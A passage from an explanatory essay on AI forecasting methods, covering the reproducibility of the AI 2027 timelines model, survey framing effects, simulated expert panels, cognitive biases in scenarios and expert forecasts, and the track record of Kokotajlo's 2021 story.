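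The agreement about pace is less impressive because the teams did not work independently. CFG had two of the OECD authors as reviewers and belonged to an informal network whose members met regularly to critique one another's scenarios. It also took early ideas about parameters from a story that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, four years before *AI 2027*. The teams may have agreed on pace because it is the most important variable, or just because people in these circles talk about it most.

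### What published code allows

Sarma and colleagues say that AI forecasting lacks, among other things, independent validation of influential models. They want outsiders to challenge the main assumptions and test how much the results depend on the inputs. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* got this kind of scrutiny because its code was public. In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal posted a long critique after working through the code and the write-up.

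The model forecasts when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder," an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineers can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends METR's trend in task length, here the length of the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. On an exponential curve, every doubling of this length takes equally long. The authors gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.65. Even infinitely many doublings then fit into a limited time:

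$$4.5+4.5(0.9)+4.5(0.9)^2+\dots=\frac{4.5}{1-0.9}=45\text{ months}$$

This formula doesn't include the starting task length. As titotal pointed out, an AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks today would reach infinite task length on the same day as one that could manage 15-minute tasks.

AI Futures Project published a full reply in December 2025, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They say that anyone who lowers the starting length should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on what AI can already do. They also defend the shape of the curve by arguing that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite task length, which a steady exponential never reaches. But they concede that their original reasoning on this point was underdeveloped.

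Access to the code also showed how much of the forecast came from personal judgment. The two main forecasters set the task length needed for a superhuman coder at 10 years and at 1.5 months, an 80-fold difference. If task length doubled every 4.5 months, this disagreement alone would move the forecast date by about 28 months. On the superexponential curve, the date would move by less than 8 months, so using that curve hides much of the disagreement. The data don't settle which curve to use. When titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's results, they matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 the task length was infinite on one curve and a few months on the other. The AI Futures Project agrees that people can draw many different lines through these data.

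Other faults were plain mistakes. A good model should roughly reproduce the recent past when run backward. When titotal ran this one backward, it implied that AI had made research about 66% faster since 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated 3% to 30%. The authors traced the mismatch largely to a bug, and fixing it moved the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. After they made all the corrections and a few improvements of their own, the method's median with Eli Lifland's inputs moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

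People can miss mistakes even when the code is public. *The practical value of flawed models* describes an earlier attempt by another outsider, who distrusted the superexponential curve and set its probability to about zero, but missed many of the other problems. People can also share a graph without the code behind it. Members of the project had shared one as the *AI 2027* prediction, but titotal found no trace of it in the code. Lifland confirmed that it was meant only to give a rough sense of the model.

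Titotal's broader complaint was that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model without strong theoretical or empirical support. The authors answer that some decisions, such as whether to start law school, depend on when you expect advanced AI to arrive, and that intuition plus a flawed model is better than intuition alone. On reproducibility, at least, the authors have the stronger argument, because other people can check code in a way they can't check a hunch. A critic found a nine-month error in theirs.

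Rerunning the code would not reproduce the story, however. Kokotajlo says the team worked on the story and the supporting research side by side for months. The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's median at the time, which was based partly on a crude early version of the model. Later modeling and new evidence moved that median to 2028 before publication. The team kept the story as it was because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year, and a rewrite would have taken a lot of work without changing the lessons. Some of the other research shaped the story more directly. The forecast of computing power went straight into it, and early work on AI goals determined the fictional AIs' goals.

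Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, said on the AI risk podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that he and his co-authors chose what they thought most likely on the main points, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, then filled in many details they knew were unlikely. A second team with the same opinions could therefore agree on the outline and still write a noticeably different story.

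### Close questions, distant answers

Surveys are the easiest of the three methods to repeat, because a second team can send the same questions to a new sample and analyze the answers the same way. Analyzing them differently can change the forecast date a lot. For example, Adamczewski's choices put the pooled 50% date for the 2023 survey at 2073.

The wording of the question matters even more. If two careful teams had tried in 2023 to find out when AI will be able to do all human work, the team that asked about tasks (HLMI) would have reported 2047, and the team that asked about occupations (full automation of labor) would have reported 2116. These dates are so far apart that a newspaper reader would have thought one team was badly wrong.

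This looks like a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its substance. The survey's two formats, fixed probabilities and fixed years, provide a cleaner test because the organizers assigned them at random. Comparing the two halves of the sample is therefore like comparing two teams that surveyed the same population in the same month. The fixed-years half gave later dates. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The published date of 2047 combines answers from both formats, so a team that used only fixed years would have announced a later date.

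The direction of change seems more reproducible than the dates. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the forecast for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Prediction markets and models based on computing power also shifted toward earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues consider this common direction robust but the exact dates highly sensitive to definitions and methods. The sources are not fully independent, though, because survey respondents, traders and modelers all follow the same news.

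Better questions would not remove all the variation. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. A large survey of such people can give a stable average, but replacing two or three members of a panel of eight or ten might change its median.

### Do two readers have the same intuition?

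Anyone can check whether a thought experiment's conclusion follows from its premises. The result is harder to reproduce when a premise depends on the reader's reaction to an imagined case. Philosophers have run experiments to test how stable such reactions are.

Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The Instability of Philosophical Intuitions*, asked students whether a man knows the temperature or merely believes it if his brain has changed, without his knowledge, so that his beliefs about the temperature are always right. Students were more willing to say that he knows if they had just read about someone who clearly lacked knowledge, and less willing if they had just read about someone who clearly had it. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent such order effects. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers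 and to other people, and the order of the cases influenced the philosophers at least as much as the others.

People from different backgrounds may also disagree. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, gave students stories in which someone has good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck. In their sample, most Western students said this was not knowledge, while most East Asian students said it was.

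Some of these findings have failed to reproduce. Ziółkowski (2021) repeated the temperature experiment and did not find the order effect. In *Gettier Across Cultures*, Machery and colleagues (2017) found that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States mostly agreed that a lucky true belief isn't knowledge. Cova and colleagues (2021) organized repeats of 40 studies in experimental philosophy and obtained the original result in about 70% of them. Intuitions are therefore probably more stable than the early reports suggested, although the order effects among professional philosophers are a reason for caution. None of these cases involved AI, and people's reactions to a machine unlike anything they have met could be more or less stable than their reactions to a lucky true belief.

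A thought experiment in the AI Futures Project's reply shows where a second reader might part ways with the first. Lifland wanted to know whether an AI far better than human coders would have an infinite task length, and imagined a company's own coders sped up 100 times. If they always performed in exactly the same way, they would finish every task in time. If luck plays a part, they can use the extra speed to try again. Suppose a normal attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the coders can make 100 independent attempts, and they can tell when one has worked. The chance that at least one succeeds is

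$$1-(1-p)^{100}$$

With *p* at 2%, this comes to 87%, comfortably above the 80% that the model requires. With *p* at 1%, it is only 63%.

Every reader will get the same figures from the formula, but readers may disagree about how *p* behaves for tasks that take people centuries, or about whether 100 attempts by the same coders would be independent. Lifland was also unsure whether the sped-up coders would be more reliable on five-month tasks, where good and bad luck have time to even out, or on five-second tasks, where it is more obvious what to do. Lifland leaned toward the longer tasks and became more confident in infinite task lengths. A reader who leaned toward the shorter tasks might not, but could at least see where they disagreed, because Lifland wrote down these doubts.

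### A panel that anyone can rerun

In 2026, Ross and Ross proposed a simulated panel in which a language model plays every expert. This would make expert judgment easier to repeat, because human experts are busy and would remember the first session, whereas a simulated panel can start afresh as often as researchers like. Ross and Ross say that their procedure takes days rather than months, that each extra run costs almost nothing, and that researchers can run several workshops in parallel.

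Their own application, on Germany's energy transition, is easier to trace than to repeat exactly, because they published the full transcripts but not all of the code. They also used a preview version of a commercial Google model. If Google withdraws it, nobody will be able to repeat the work with the same simulated experts.

Ross and Ross ran 10,000 simulations with randomly altered scores, but all of them started from the output of one workshop. On a scale from −3 to +3, the typical change was 0.2 for the scores that the simulated experts were most confident about and 1.5 for those they were least confident about. This tests whether the pathways hold up if the panel's scores were somewhat wrong, but not whether a second simulated workshop would have chosen the same 15 variables. The confidence levels also came from the same model, so an overconfident model would make the results look more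 robust than they are.

Even a panel that gave identical answers every time might not be valid. If the model always answers that public acceptance strongly promotes the building of power lines, it may have learned a sound finding, or it may be repeating a popular assumption from its training text. Running it again can't show which. Instructions can also make answers consistent without making them valid. In a later step, ten simulated stakeholders chose one pathway from a short list under instructions to prefer those that reach net-zero emissions by 2050, unless they could justify an exception. They chose a net-zero pathway. Most reruns would presumably produce the same choice, but that agreement would reflect the instructions more than conditions in Germany.

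Ross and Ross don't compare their simulated panel with a human one. Researchers could do so by having several human experts and the model score the same variables, then checking whether the model differs from the experts by more than the experts differ from one another. The matrix would have to be unpublished, because the model might otherwise recall the answers. Agreement still wouldn't prove the scores right, since the experts could share the same mistake. To test accuracy, researchers would need the panel to forecast events after its training data ends, then score the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

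## Which errors of judgment does each method invite or correct?

Two teams that use the same method can agree and both be wrong, because most people make certain mistakes when they judge what is likely. Scenarios, forecasts and thought experiments each encourage some of these mistakes and help people avoid others. For readers of detailed stories about AI, the most important mistake is the conjunction fallacy, judging a detailed combination of events more likely than one of its parts.

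### Linda and the ten-step story

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a fictional woman called Linda to their participants. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and she joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In a version with just those two statements, 85% of respondents thought the second more likely, according to Charness, Karni and Levin (2010).

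They can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 5 in 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 5 in 100 are feminist bank tellers. In symbols:

$$P(A\text{ and }B)\le P(A)$$

People who rate Linda as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller may be taking "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, but that can't be the whole explanation. Tversky and Kahneman showed some participants only the single claim and others only the combination, along with the same filler statements. *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, by Collins, reports that the combination still got an average rank of 3.3 and the single claim 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. Far fewer people make the mistake when asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description, perhaps because it is then easier to see that one group lies inside the other.

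Professional forecasters make the same mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes a 1982 experiment in which one group of forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its forecast required two things to happen. The invasion supplies a reason for the break in relations, which makes the break easier to believe. Yudkowsky suggests counting the details that a favorite futurist adds to each prediction.

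Scenario writers add such reasons on purpose, since a story without causes would teach readers little. Suppose an AI story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. Every step looks like a safe bet, but the chance of the whole story is the product of all ten:

$$P(S_1)\times P(S_2\mid S_1)\times\dots\times P(S_{10}\mid S_1,\dots,S_9)=0.8^{10}\approx 0.11$$

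(The vertical bar means "given that.") The story has about an 11% chance of coming true. Even if every step were 95% likely, the chance would be only 60%.

Any sufficiently detailed account of the next decade is very unlikely, including the one that will turn out to be true, so a low probability like this is no reason to discard a scenario. The mistake is to feel more certain of an outcome because someone has described in detail how it might happen.

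### Too many multiplications

Skeptics can misuse the same arithmetic. Someone lists ten things that would have to happen before AI causes a catastrophe, gives each an 80% chance, and announces that the risk is 11%. This works only if the catastrophe really needs all ten. If it could come about some other way, the calculation gives the chance of one route and not of the outcome:

$$P(\text{outcome})=P(\text{story})+P(\text{not the story})\times P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{not the story})$$

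Suppose the outcome has a 40% chance of happening if the story doesn't come true. Its total probability is then 0.107 + 0.893 × 0.4 = 0.464, or about 46%, more than four times the first answer of 10.7%.

People also tend to estimate the chance of each step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Someone might give a 50% chance that a company builds an enormous data center and a 50% chance that it trains an enormous model, then multiply them to get a 25% chance of both. But a company that has paid for the data center will almost certainly use it. If the chance of training the model is 95% once the data center is built, the chance of both is 47.5%.

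The forecaster also chooses the number of steps. A step with an 80% chance can be split into two smaller steps, each with a chance of about 89%. A forecaster who gives both smaller steps 80% out of habit gets a combined chance of 64%. If the same forecaster splits all ten steps this way, the estimated risk falls from 11% to about 1%, although the actual risk hasn't changed.

Both corrections apply to *AI 2027*. The chance that it all happens as written is close to zero, and its authors knew that many of the details were unlikely. But we can infer very little from that about the chance that AI takes over AI research within a few years, which doesn't depend on whether the leading company's rivals are three or nine months behind.

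### Do scenarios make people less sure of themselves?

Companies adopted scenarios partly in the hope that considering several futures would correct managers' overconfidence about any one of them. Few researchers have tested this. In *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, Crawford (2021) searched databases up to 2018 and narrowed 3,758 records to 16 publications that examined how scenarios affect judgment, which reported conflicting results.

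In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker had business students forecast quantities related to issues they had chosen, such as a firm's profit margin or market share, and give a range around each forecast. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges, which suggests less confidence. But in another of his experiments, according to Crawford, students' ranges narrowed after they wrote scripts for extreme high and low outcomes. Schoemaker attributed this to the extremes being hard to believe.

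*Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996) reports the opposite of Schoemaker's main result. Its 186 subjects read one scenario, two or none, then forecast a quantity such as Chicago's murder rate or the world's population over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and two conflicting scenarios raised confidence as much as one. Yet Crawford reports that people who had read opposing scenarios also gave wider ranges, so they allowed for more possible outcomes while feeling surer of their own forecasts. An organizer who wants to know whether a workshop has made officials more cautious should therefore ask them for a range, because their stated confidence may be misleading.

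The experiments differed in several ways. Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew their topics well and had up to a week, while Kuhn and Sniezek's subjects had under 45 minutes. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) noticed in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* that confidence rose in the studies where researchers gave people finished scenarios and fell in those where people wrote their own. If that pattern holds for AI, the teams at CFG and the OECD may have become less certain as they wrote, while their readers became more certain of whatever they already expected. Nobody has tested this with AI scenarios, and Schoemaker's result with extreme scripts doesn't fit the pattern.

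Scenarios did better against the framing effect. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment in which 252 graduate management students did a full scenario exercise, did part of one, used standard strategy tools, or did none of these. The full exercise reduced the framing effect and led students to rate the quality of their decisions more highly than the standard tools did. Crawford notes that the partial exercise may have been no better than nothing, so a ministry that hands out finished AI scenarios at the start of a meeting may not get the benefit of a full workshop. The students also rated their own decisions after spending a day on the exercise, which may have biased their ratings.

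### Experts in the field

Officials making thirty-year investments face a very different task from students forecasting murder rates. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied real workshops at three US transportation agencies. Before seeing any scenario, executives, planners and other invited experts filled in a questionnaire on whether the agency should make each investment on a list, such as highways and rail lines, and how sure they were. Each expert then discussed one scenario in a group and voted on the investments with poker chips. Later everyone saw all the scenarios and how the other groups had voted. The experts filled in the same questionnaire again after each of these two stages.

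Experts' average confidence hardly changed, because some became surer and others less sure. At a seaport, it went from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 is certainty. But after seeing all the scenarios, experts had changed their recommendation or their confidence in 70% of cases at the port and 55% at a state transportation department. The port experts who had been completely certain might have needed the exercise most, but they changed only about 37% of their judgments after a single scenario, compared with 71% for the whole group.

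At the third agency, 27 experts chose among four investment strategies that ranged from building specific projects to setting money aside for later decisions. The least flexible strategy's share of choices fell from 65% to 50%, while a more flexible strategy's share rose from 12% to 23%. This is encouraging for AI policymakers. An official who can't tell whether progress will stall or accelerate probably gains more from choosing rules that are easy to change than from feeling slightly more or less confident.

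The studies had no control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice for their actual plans. Some of the changes might have happened without scenarios. People who answer the same question twice on a seven-point scale often give a different answer the second time, and a day of talking with other experts can change minds whatever the topic. Phadnis and colleagues did find a pattern that random changes wouldn't produce. When experts changed their minds about an investment, 63% of the changes were in its favor if their group had voted it useful in its scenario, and 69% were against it if the group had voted it wasteful. But each expert had taken part in the group's discussion and vote, so colleagues may have persuaded them as much as the scenario did.

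### When the chances add up to 158%

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scored political experts' forecasts for two decades, found that scenario exercises could make their forecasts worse. In one exercise, experts imagined various ways that Canada might break up. The probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100% beforehand and an average of 158% afterward, the economist Bryan Caplan reports in *Mind Wide Open*. Thinking through each possibility made it seem likelier, but the experts didn't lower their probabilities for the others. Their forecasts also became less accurate, because they had raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen.

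Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs," who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes," who combine many ideas and criticize their own. Foxes usually forecast better, but according to LeCompte's review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, they did worse in the scenario exercises because they took each new story seriously, while hedgehogs dismissed the odd ones. Scenarios also inflated probability estimates more among specialists than among other professionals, and more when the stories were detailed or described change rather than continuity. When Tetlock pointed out that the probabilities added up to more than 100%, hedgehogs mostly went back to their earlier numbers, but foxes' revised estimates still reflected some of what they had imagined.

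AI scenarios have every feature that made this worse. They describe enormous changes in great detail, and many of their readers are open-minded specialists. CFG's five scenarios have two endings each. A reader who thinks each of the ten endings is "perhaps 15%" likely has assigned a total of 150%, without counting futures that CFG never wrote about. Dividing every number by the total would bring the sum back to 100%, but the outcomes with vivid stories would still have too large a share.

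Schoemaker thought that planners could use this weakness. People are overconfident, so they give too little weight to futures outside the one they expect. They also find detailed stories more believable than they should, so a detailed story about a neglected future can offset their overconfidence. Suppose a chip company's managers put the chance of a blockade of Taiwan at 1%, read a detailed scenario about one, and raise their estimate to 10%. If the evidence supports 8%, the scenario has made their estimate more accurate.

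If the evidence supports only 0.5%, the scenario has made a small error much larger. The managers can't learn from a scenario which situation they are in, because it adds no evidence about blockades. Schoemaker's experiments show how strong the second bias is. Crawford reports that his students gave a higher probability to several causes producing an event than to one of those causes producing it, and assumed links between events that were mathematically impossible. The technique makes sense when managers have good reason to think they have ignored something. Tetlock's experts started with probabilities that added up correctly, and for them the technique did harm.

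### Stories that people leave out or ignore

Scenarios can widen people's thinking only if someone writes the uncomfortable ones and readers take them seriously. Crawford describes a study by Bradfield in which student groups built scenarios mostly from recent news events and resisted when facilitators encouraged them to consider more extreme outcomes. A workshop on AI held the week after a famous hacking incident would probably produce several scenarios about hacking.

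The briefing at the start can also influence what participants imagine. In Crawford's own experiments, volunteers received descriptions of an organization, such as a zoo or a confectionery company, that made its situation look either threatening or fairly safe. Crawford concludes that even very small changes in information can bias several parts of scenario thinking. Two AI workshops may therefore end with different stories only because one opened with a talk on extinction and the other with a talk on medical research.

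One possible remedy is to change what facilitators ask for. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire (2025) had people give values for extreme outcomes in a simulated two-uncertainties workshop. Some were asked to think in terms of what was "probable," others "plausible" and others "surprising." Derbyshire reports that the adapted method helped people to expect surprises. This is useful for AI, where a group that considers only plausible outcomes can easily exclude the most important ones.

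Readers may still ignore a frightening scenario about their own work. Newby-Clark and colleagues asked each of 81 students to write a best-case, worst-case or realistic account of how they would finish a school assignment, and then to predict when they would really finish. The realistic accounts looked much like the best cases, and writing a worst case made no difference to the final predictions. Two-thirds finished later than they had predicted, and 20% missed the deadline, though none had expected to.

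In a later experiment, people did take pessimistic scenarios into account when they predicted how long someone *else* would take. They seem to discount such scenarios in their own case because they want their plans to succeed. If so, staff at an AI company may write a convincing account of how their safety plan fails and still expect it to work, while outsiders who read the same account adjust their forecasts. That is a reason to have outsiders judge the scenarios, though findings about school assignments may not apply to something as serious as a safety plan.

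Showing people a good future next to a bad one can itself distort how they judge each. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019) describes two experiments in which people forecast product sales or a stock index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Their forecasts depended on whether they had also seen the opposite scenario, which should have made no difference because each forecast was about a separate imagined world. Readers of *AI 2027* see a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending together, and may judge each differently than if they had read it alone.

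### How a likely year became a prediction

*AI 2027* also shows how a scenario's date can be mistaken for a firm prediction. Its title names a year, and its authors said they were aiming for accuracy, so many readers thought they were saying that AI would surpass people in 2027. On November 22, 2025, nearly eight months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note "to prevent misunderstandings," explaining that they didn't know exactly when artificial general intelligence would arrive. Their most likely year had been 2027, but their medians were somewhat later.

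The year a forecaster considers most likely can still be unlikely. If they give it 20% and every other year less, they think there is an 80% chance that it's wrong. A scenario has to set an event on a particular date, so its plot can't easily show the other 80%. Readers may remember the plot but not a footnote about medians.

The original text of AI 2027 described its scenario as one of many possible futures. It also called its task impossible, comparing it to predicting how a third world war would go if it broke out in 2027. Readers who ignored these warnings share some of the blame for the misreading. Even so, a plain sentence under the title giving the median forecast and a range of years would have been easy to add. If 2027 passes without superhuman AI, people who thought the scenario was a firm prediction will unfairly conclude that all of it failed, including the arguments that never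 depended on the date.

### What experts get wrong

A survey respondent who gives three probabilities and no story avoids most of these problems but introduces others. Experts tend to be overconfident, giving ranges that are too narrow and 90% forecasts that come true less than 90% of the time. LeCompte reports that Tetlock's specialists forecast about as well as professionals from other fields. Both groups overestimated the probability of change, and the specialists did so more. The experts who appeared most in the media tended to be the most overconfident. Journalists prefer a guest who says that AI will take half of all jobs by 2030 to one who gives a range of 5% to 50%, so the public hears a biased selection of expert opinion even when the experts as a group are reasonable.

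AI experts may not share the tendency of Tetlock's experts to predict too much change. Tetlock's experts were forecasting politics, where most things stay the same from one year to the next. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's late-2025 survey expected progress on hard programming problems to come years later than it did.

Having people write down reasons why they might be wrong can reduce overconfidence. Newby-Clark and colleagues describe a study from 1980 in which people who listed reasons for and against their answer became less overconfident. A second experiment in the same study didn't repeat that result, but it did show that reasons against had a greater effect than reasons for. People seem to find the supporting reasons without help.

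Experts also remember their forecasts as better than they were, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that many of Tetlock's experts claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. Written records make such claims easy to check. Scenarios can help too. Tetlock found that imagining other ways events might have turned out partly corrected the experts' memories of their forecasts. But the exercise had its usual drawback, since the experts gave those alternative histories probabilities that added up to far more than 100%.

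### Who gets asked, and who else is in the room

A survey can be biased even if every answer in it is sensible. If 600 of 1,000 researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and the other 400 put it at 10%, the median is 1%. But if one in ten of the unworried researchers and one in five of the worried ones reply to a survey, there will be 60 answers of 1% and 80 of 10%, so the survey's median will be 10%. The mean moves much less, from 4.6% to 6.1%.

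Neutral invitations reduce this danger, and AI Impacts' checks on its respondents suggest that worried researchers didn't produce its result. Selection also happens years earlier, when people choose careers, and that is harder to remove. People who think AI might cause a catastrophe are more likely to specialize in AI risk, so a panel of these specialists will include many who were worried before they became experts. Their estimates may still be right, since doctors who study a disease also tend to have thought it important beforehand. But agreement within such a panel is weaker evidence than it looks, as is agreement among people who build AI because they expect it to do good.

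Experts who meet can also influence one another. Crawford interviewed three people who had taken part in scenario workshops at their companies. One said that whatever the group discussed, "our boss always had the final say," and another said the process became political very fast. A junior engineer in such a workshop has little reason to argue for a future in which the boss's favorite project fails.

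Discussion can nevertheless improve forecasts a great deal. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned volunteers to forecast alone, alone with a view of other people's forecasts, or in online teams of up to 25. They knew the dangers of groups, which include members who do no work, groupthink, and "herding," in which people copy a popular number without thinking. In the first year, the teams were the most accurate and the isolated forecasters the least. Among people with no training in forecasting, the advantage grew as each question's closing date approached. Teams scored 0.42 in the first week and 0.22 in the last, while individuals went from 0.44 to 0.31. (Mellers and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better.)

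These teams differed from a company workshop in ways that probably mattered. The organizers had taught members to demand evidence and to criticize one another constructively. The website didn't systematically display teammates' numbers, and nobody's boss was on the team. Members also knew they would soon find out whether they were right. A panel discussing AI in 2050 lacks that safeguard, so it has a greater need for private estimates before and after the discussion.

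### Is AI always 15 to 25 years away?

People often accuse AI experts of another bias, that they always predict human-level AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years. That is close enough to attract interest and funding, but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check the prediction. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions and found some support for the charge. More than a third fell in about that range, though most fell outside it.

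Surveys can test the charge that experts always say "about 20 years." If it were true, the forecast date would move one year later every year. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date moved earlier. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2060 in the 2022 round, 2047 in the 2023 round and 2042 in the answers from December 2024. In less than three years, the forecast wait fell from 38 years to 24 and then to about 18.

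Some recent forecasts fall in the suspicious range. In spring 2026, the median forecast for AI that outperforms top professionals was 2050 among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and 2047 among its superforecasters, or 24 and 21 years away. Others are far outside the range. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI able to replace a company's research staff would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

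A cluster of predictions at 20 years doesn't prove bias. Different people made the old predictions, about different kinds of machine, and a person who says "20 years" only once hasn't postponed anything. Showing that experts keep moving the date would require asking the same people about the same milestone for many years. The institute's expert panel could eventually provide that evidence. So far, the claim fits some past predictions fairly well but fits the recent surveys badly.

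### Vivid machines and borrowed plots

Thought experiments avoid the biases that come from selecting respondents or having a boss in the room, but they depend heavily on imagination. Newby-Clark and colleagues cite research showing that people who are told to imagine or explain an event become more convinced that it will happen. A reader who pictures paperclip factories spreading across the Earth may become more worried without having accepted any premise of Bostrom's argument. Another reader may find paperclips so ridiculous that they never look at the premises. In both cases, it helps to write out the premises and read them without the story.

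Fiction causes a related problem, which Yudkowsky calls generalizing from fictional evidence. In *The Terminator*, a military computer network turns on humanity and the survivors fight back. The filmmakers chose those events because they make a good film, but someone who has seen it may feel that they have some experience of conflict with AI and that people would have a fair chance of winning. Films in which a machine wins quickly and quietly are rare because the heroes would have nothing to do, so their rarity isn't evidence of how likely that outcome is.

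An idea's appearance in a story is not evidence for or against it. People who dismiss AI risk as "just science fiction" therefore make the same mistake as people who believe in it because of a story. Novelists wrote about tanks and trips to the Moon before engineers built the machines.

Stories can still give researchers hypotheses to test, but it is a mistake to treat their plots as observations. Scenarios invite the same mistake, especially when they are well written. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the fun parts of *AI 2027* are Scott Alexander's and the boring parts are theirs. The boring parts are more useful to a reader deciding how far to believe the scenario.

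Imagined cases also correct the habit of expecting future AI to be just a better version of today's systems, which is why Steinhardt recommends them. But researchers have tested fewer remedies for the errors caused by vividness and fiction than for most of the others.

| Error | Method most exposed | Tested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy | Single detailed storylines | Ask how many cases out of 100; this greatly reduces the error |
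| Probabilities that add up to more than 100% | Sets of scenarios | Short training that includes a warning about it; this improved accuracy somewhat |
| Ignoring bad outcomes for one's own plans | Scenarios written by insiders | Ask outsiders to predict; they take the bad outcomes into account |
| Framing effect | Surveys | A full scenario exercise; this reduced the effect in students' decisions |
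| Overconfidence | Expert forecasts | List reasons against the forecast; results are mixed |
| Hindsight bias | Expert forecasts | Imagine how events could have gone differently; this partly corrects memories |
| Group pressure | Workshops and panels | Teams trained to criticize constructively; they beat people working alone |
| Selection of respondents | Surveys | None that removes it; comparing people who reply with those who don't can reveal it |
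| Vividness and reasoning from fiction | Thought experiments | None tested for AI; writing out the premises is the usual advice |

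## How accurate has each method been about AI?

Scenario writers have a track record only where they offered a single storyline as their best guess, because no one can score a set of equally plausible stories as they would a dated claim or a probability whose deadline has passed. Daniel Kokotajlo has one of the longest such track records.

### A story from 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued up to 2026. He expected real events to diverge from his story quickly. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviewed the story's accuracy with him.

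| Year in the story | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies tune language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | Right |
| 2023 | Revenue covers the cost of training within a year or so | Right |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the controls came in 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong; the shortage got worse |
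| 2024 | Excitement fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | Wrong |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda surges, and the internet splits into ideological territories | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Happened in 2022, against people who didn't know they were playing an AI |
| 2025 | Developers care less about bigger models and more about letting models work longer | Right |
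| 2026 | AI assistants become useful for serious work | Right |
| 2026 | Those assistants come from training on games | Wrong; developers used math, coding and web research |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | Too low; more than a billion do |
| 2026 | AI has not sped up economic growth | Right so far |

Kokotajlo was most accurate about the order of the technical steps. Text predictors became chatbots, chatbots learned to write notes to themselves before answering, and developers then built agents that call on other agents. He told Collier that at each step he had asked what the obvious next one would be, and that he was somewhat lucky with the exact years.

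Kokotajlo did worse on politics and construction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists the early arrival of chip controls and the missing wave of propaganda among his errors. His story also mentions "Harris' election" in passing, but Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election. Kokotajlo isn't certain that he was wrong about propaganda, since the people who run bot farms don't publish their results, and some claims about hidden activity may never be firmly scored.

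It's also hard to score a forecast that predicts the right outcome but the wrong path to it. AI assistants arrived when predicted, but not through work on Diplomacy and video games, as the forecast had expected. An investor who only wanted to know whether assistants would be useful by 2026 would count the forecast as correct, but a regulator who had spent five years watching game-playing AI because of it would not.

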